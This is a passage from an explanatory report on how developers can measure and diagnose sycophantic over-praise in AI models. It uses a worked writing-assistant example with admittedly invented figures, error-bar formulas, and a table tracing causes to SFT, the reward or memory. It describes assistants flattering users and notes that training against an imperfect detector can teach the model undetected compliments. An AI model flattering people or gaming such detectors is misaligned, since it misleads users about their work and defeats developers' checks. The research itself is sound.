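The reward alone adds 4 percentage points and the new memory alone adds 2. Together they bring the figure to 48%. Adding their separate effects would give only 36%, so the other 12 points come from the combination. Comparing users' ratings across the same four groups would also show whether people liked the flattery or only the better memory.

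The developer should survey a random sample of users in each group twice, once on the day they get the advice and again six weeks later, when they have seen how it turned out. Suppose 72% of users with the flattering version are satisfied on the day, compared with 64% of those with the plain version, and six weeks later the figures are 50% and 61%. The flattering version leads by 8 points at first but trails by 11 once users have seen the results. Some users will blame the assistant for bad luck, but random assignment should spread bad luck evenly between the versions.

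The follow-up has to include people who have stopped using the assistant, or the version that drives away more dissatisfied users will look better. The developer should also ask what people did, such as whether they signed a lease, because someone who still believes a false assessment has no reason to regret relying on it. Delayed answers are easier to use for choosing between versions than for training. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as retention, can be much harder to predict from individual replies than hearts.

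### Holdout groups and forced changes

A holdout group is a small random share of users, perhaps 1%, that the developer keeps on an old model through several updates. If each of five updates adds 4 points of flattery, no single A/B test may cause alarm, but comparing the latest model with the holdout group shows the full 20 points. If OpenAI had kept such a group on the model from before March 2025, it could have measured the combined effect of both sycophantic updates. Irvine and colleagues used a short version of this design, with 30-day groups, and describe the approach as challenging and expensive.

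Holdout users also miss improvements in ability and safety. This affects their ratings and may put them at risk. A better holdout group for this question gets a version of the new model trained without the reward from user feedback, so that little else differs between the groups. It should include new users as well as long-standing ones, who may already be used to praise.

When a company has to replace a model, it can measure how the change affects users by switching them over in random order. Suppose satisfaction falls from 70% to 58% among the first to switch, and from 70% to 67% among those still waiting, who have only read about the change. The replacement itself then accounts for 9 of the 12 points. The company should follow both groups for as long as the second can wait, because some of the loss may come from having to learn a new tool and fade within weeks.

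To separate casual users from attached ones, the developer has to group people by how they used the old model, and do so before they hear about the change. Grouping them afterwards by who protested would mix attachment with anger at the company. If satisfaction falls by 2 points among casual users and by 25 among people who had confided in the old model every day, the overall average would not describe either group.

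## Combining the results into a verdict

A developer who has run several of these tests still has to decide what the results mean together. For example, an assistant that gives people feedback on their writing may be praising it too much. All figures for this assistant are invented.

### The measurements

The developer first needs a rule for how much praise is too much. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2026) subtracts the praise a situation warrants from the praise a reply contains, and counts any shortfall as zero. Work warrants more praise the better it is for someone of that user's ability, so a five-year-old who gets a simple sum right warrants more than an engineer who does. By this measure, GPT-5.4 over-praised in 15.1% of its replies overall and in 53.9% of its replies on moral reasoning. The threshold is still a matter of judgment, and two teachers, each with more than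 30 years in the classroom, agreed only moderately on which replies were excessive (0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The developer applies the rule to 1,000 requests for feedback on drafts that an editor considers ordinary, one from each of 1,000 users.

| Version answering the 1,000 requests | Replies that over-praise |
|---|---|
| Base model | 20% |
| After SFT | 54% |
| After preference-based training (final model) | 66% |
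| Final model with the user's memory profile, as served | 72% |

The developer next tests the reward by scoring pairs of replies that match in length and warmth, where one over-praises and the other is fair. The over-praising reply scores 0.20 points higher on average, and the gap among the model's own replies is about the same. Retraining the SFT checkpoint with this bias removed from the reward lowers the rate of over-praise from 66% to 55%.

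Finally, another 800 users each see two unlabelled replies to a draft of their own, and 55% choose the over-praising one. Half of them, picked at random, then use the current assistant for four weeks, while the other half use a plainer version. When they choose again, on a new draft, 50% of the first half and 46% of the second pick the praise, or 48% overall. The developer then shows everyone an editor's assessment of the draft and lets them choose once more. Now 30% pick the praise. (All 800 finish, which no real trial manages.)

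### The training effect and the excess

training effect = 66 − 20 = 46 points

excess over immediate preference = 72 − 55 = 17 points

excess over informed preference = 72 − 30 = 42 points

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas for the uncertainty. A share p measured on n independent people or requests has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The standard error is 1.4 points for the served rate and 1.8 for the choice share. To get the standard error of the difference, the developer squares both, adds them and takes the square root, which gives 2.3 points. With 95% intervals, the first excess is 17 ± 4.4 points and the second is 42 ± 4.2.

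Checkpoints answer the same requests, so the developer can get a more precise estimate by comparing them request by request. Suppose preference-based training made 180 fair replies over-praising and 60 over-praising replies fair. The 12-point rise in over-praising then has a margin of error of 2.9 points, compared with 4.3 if the developer ignores the pairing. If training as a whole changed 490 replies one way and 30 the other, the paired margin for its effect is 3.4 points.

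These margins assume that the requests are independent. They wouldn't be if the developer had taken ten requests from each of 100 users, because requests from the same user would resemble each other. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one benchmark. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40–60% too small. If they were 60% too small here, the true margin would be two and a half times the reported one, and the first excess would be 17 points, give or take 11, which is still above zero.

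The four-week comparison is much less certain. The two halves differ by 4 points, with a margin of error of 7, so exposure may have created some of the demand or none of it.

### How many people to ask

Suppose the developer wants to know whether a majority chooses praise. Telling a true share of 55% from 50% takes:

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780 people

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If 16% of participants drop out before the final choice, the developer has to recruit about 930. If the true share were 60%, about 190 people would be enough, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

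A majority matters for choosing a default, but the excess depends on the gap between 55% and 72%. About 60 people would be enough to detect that gap if the developer knew the served rate exactly. Comparing two groups requires far more people. Detecting a difference between 50% and 45% takes about 1,560 people in each group, so a trial with 400 in each was unlikely to settle whether exposure created a preference.

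### From the results to an answer

In the table, "informed users" are those who have seen an expert's assessment of their work.

| Answer | Pattern of results | Single result that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted and served in proportion | The excess is near zero in every group of users, including informed ones | Informed users choose the behaviour much less often than they get it |
| Wanted but exaggerated | Many informed users choose it, but the assistant supplies it clearly more often | Informed users almost never choose it |
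| Unwanted but rewarded | Few informed users choose it, and the reward favours it | Retraining without the reward's bias leaves the rate unchanged |
| Unrewarded side effect | Few informed users choose it, and the reward is neutral or opposed to it | The reward used in training turns out to favour it among the model's own replies |
| Want created by exposure | People choose it more after weeks of it than after weeks of a plain version, and learning the same facts does not have this effect | Newcomers choose it just as often before any exposure |

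The writing assistant's praise is wanted but exaggerated. Three in ten users choose praise even after reading the editor's view, but the assistant gives it more than twice as often. If only 3% of users had chosen it, the praise would have counted as unwanted.

The cause is more mixed than the label suggests. A lead of 0.20 corresponds to raters who pick praise 55% of the time, as users did in the blind test. The reward therefore reflected immediate preference accurately, and optimization amplified it. In the formula from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a tilt strength of about 2.5 raises the rate from 54% to 66%. But 34 of the 46 points arrived during SFT, before this reward was used. Most of the training effect is therefore a side effect of the example answers, even though some users like the result.

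This verdict only covers praise. Yao and colleagues found different origins for two kinds of factual deference, so the developer would have to repeat the work for agreement or emotional escalation.

### Four ways to misread the results

Suppose 80% of the assistant's ratings are thumbs-ups, but 70% of users turn down its praise once they know what an editor thinks. Users may have been rating the suggestions that came with the praise, so the ratings don't show that they want the praise. Early ratings can also overstate lasting appeal, as Kirk and colleagues found with relationship-seeking assistants.

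Tracing a behaviour to a training stage doesn't show that people's preferences caused it either. The 12 points added by preference-based training would look the same whether or not people had compared the replies. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that Olmo 3's preference stage raised sycophantic agreement, although models had written and labelled the pairs. The developer can link the 12 points to a preference for praise only because it tested the reward and retrained without the bias.

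Averages also mislead by hiding differences between users. A developer who aims for zero average excess without knowing who wants over-praise can do worse than one whose assistant never over-praises. For example, the informed share of 30% might consist of 50% among people writing for pleasure and 10% among an equal number writing job applications. Cutting over-praise to 30% of replies would bring the average excess to zero, but if the assistant chose those replies at random, 42% of all replies would still be of the kind the user did not choose, compared with only 30% if it never over-praised.

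Finally, behaviour that users don't want doesn't necessarily come from preference data. Here the memory profile alone adds 6 points, without any training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured a similar effect in 14 models. Placing a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of someone else made little difference.

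### What each level of access allows

An outside auditor with only a user account could establish much of this. The auditor could recruit writers, submit their drafts, score the replies and run the blind test. This would measure the excess for those writers, though perhaps not for the product's real users. Switching memory off would show the 6 points due to memory. The auditor could also use paired prompts. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, when the user claimed to really like a piece of work, an uninstructed assistant gave more positive feedback on the same work in 94.7% of comparisons, excluding ties.

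*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because the outputs are concrete evidence about the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more. This access is not enough to explain the praise, because the same 72% could come from the example answers, the reward or the product's hidden instructions.

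With open checkpoints, researchers can fill in the first three rows of the table of rates. If the developer has also published the training data, they can repeat a training stage with different examples or a different reward, which gives the best available evidence about causes. They can't measure a served rate, because they don't see what users ask or what a company adds to the model in its product. Their findings may also not hold for a larger commercial model.

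Only the developer can do everything in the worked case, because it has the real requests, the reward model and the ability to assign users to versions. But if another company's model wrote the SFT examples, the developer can show that the assistant learned the praise from them, but not why the other model praised so much.

### What to change

The developer of the writing assistant should start with the example answers. Fixing only the reward would leave the final model at 55%, or about 61% with memory if memory's effect stays the same, which is still twice what informed users choose. Yang and colleagues also recommend starting by selecting data for pretraining and SFT. For memory, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest summarising profiles differently, or leaving them out when a task calls for correction.

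Fair feedback can also be warm. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) describes a writing tool that combines criticism with praise for specific achievements. People who tried it rated this balance higher than any other quality of its feedback.

Other verdicts would call for other changes:

- If the praise is wanted and served in proportion, the developer should leave it alone and repeat the choice test after major updates.
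- If it is unwanted but rewarded, the reward needs correcting, through different raters, new instructions for an AI judge or a penalty on over-praise. A penalty requires a reliable detector. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* warns that training against an imperfect one risks exploiting its errors, so the model might learn compliments that the detector misses.
- If it is an unrewarded side effect, collecting better human ratings would do little. The developer should replace the example answers, or the models that wrote the preference pairs.
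- If exposure created the want, new users can start with the plainer version. Existing users are harder, because the change takes away something they now like.

### Where a value judgment remains

Whether to count the excess as 17 points or 42 depends on whether a choice made without knowing the editor's view should matter at all, which the developer cannot settle by collecting more data.

The 30% who knowingly choose flattery pose a harder problem. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI, excludes flattery that the user explicitly requested from its scoring. That is a reasonable way to respect someone who wants encouragement with a hobby, but it is less convincing for someone about to send the draft to an employer. OpenAI's rule against encouraging dependent relationships shows that a developer may refuse some things that users ask for.

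Evidence of harm can inform this decision. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* found no detectable difference in the quality of emails that 198 people revised with feedback from more or less sycophantic assistants, though the tasks may have been too easy to reveal one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic but on average still moved people's decisions away from their initial leanings, apparently because it also gave them useful information. Sycophancy may therefore do less harm than its critics expect, at least on everyday tasks. Even if it did none, developers could still disagree about whether an assistant should call a dull poem brilliant because the poet asked it to.
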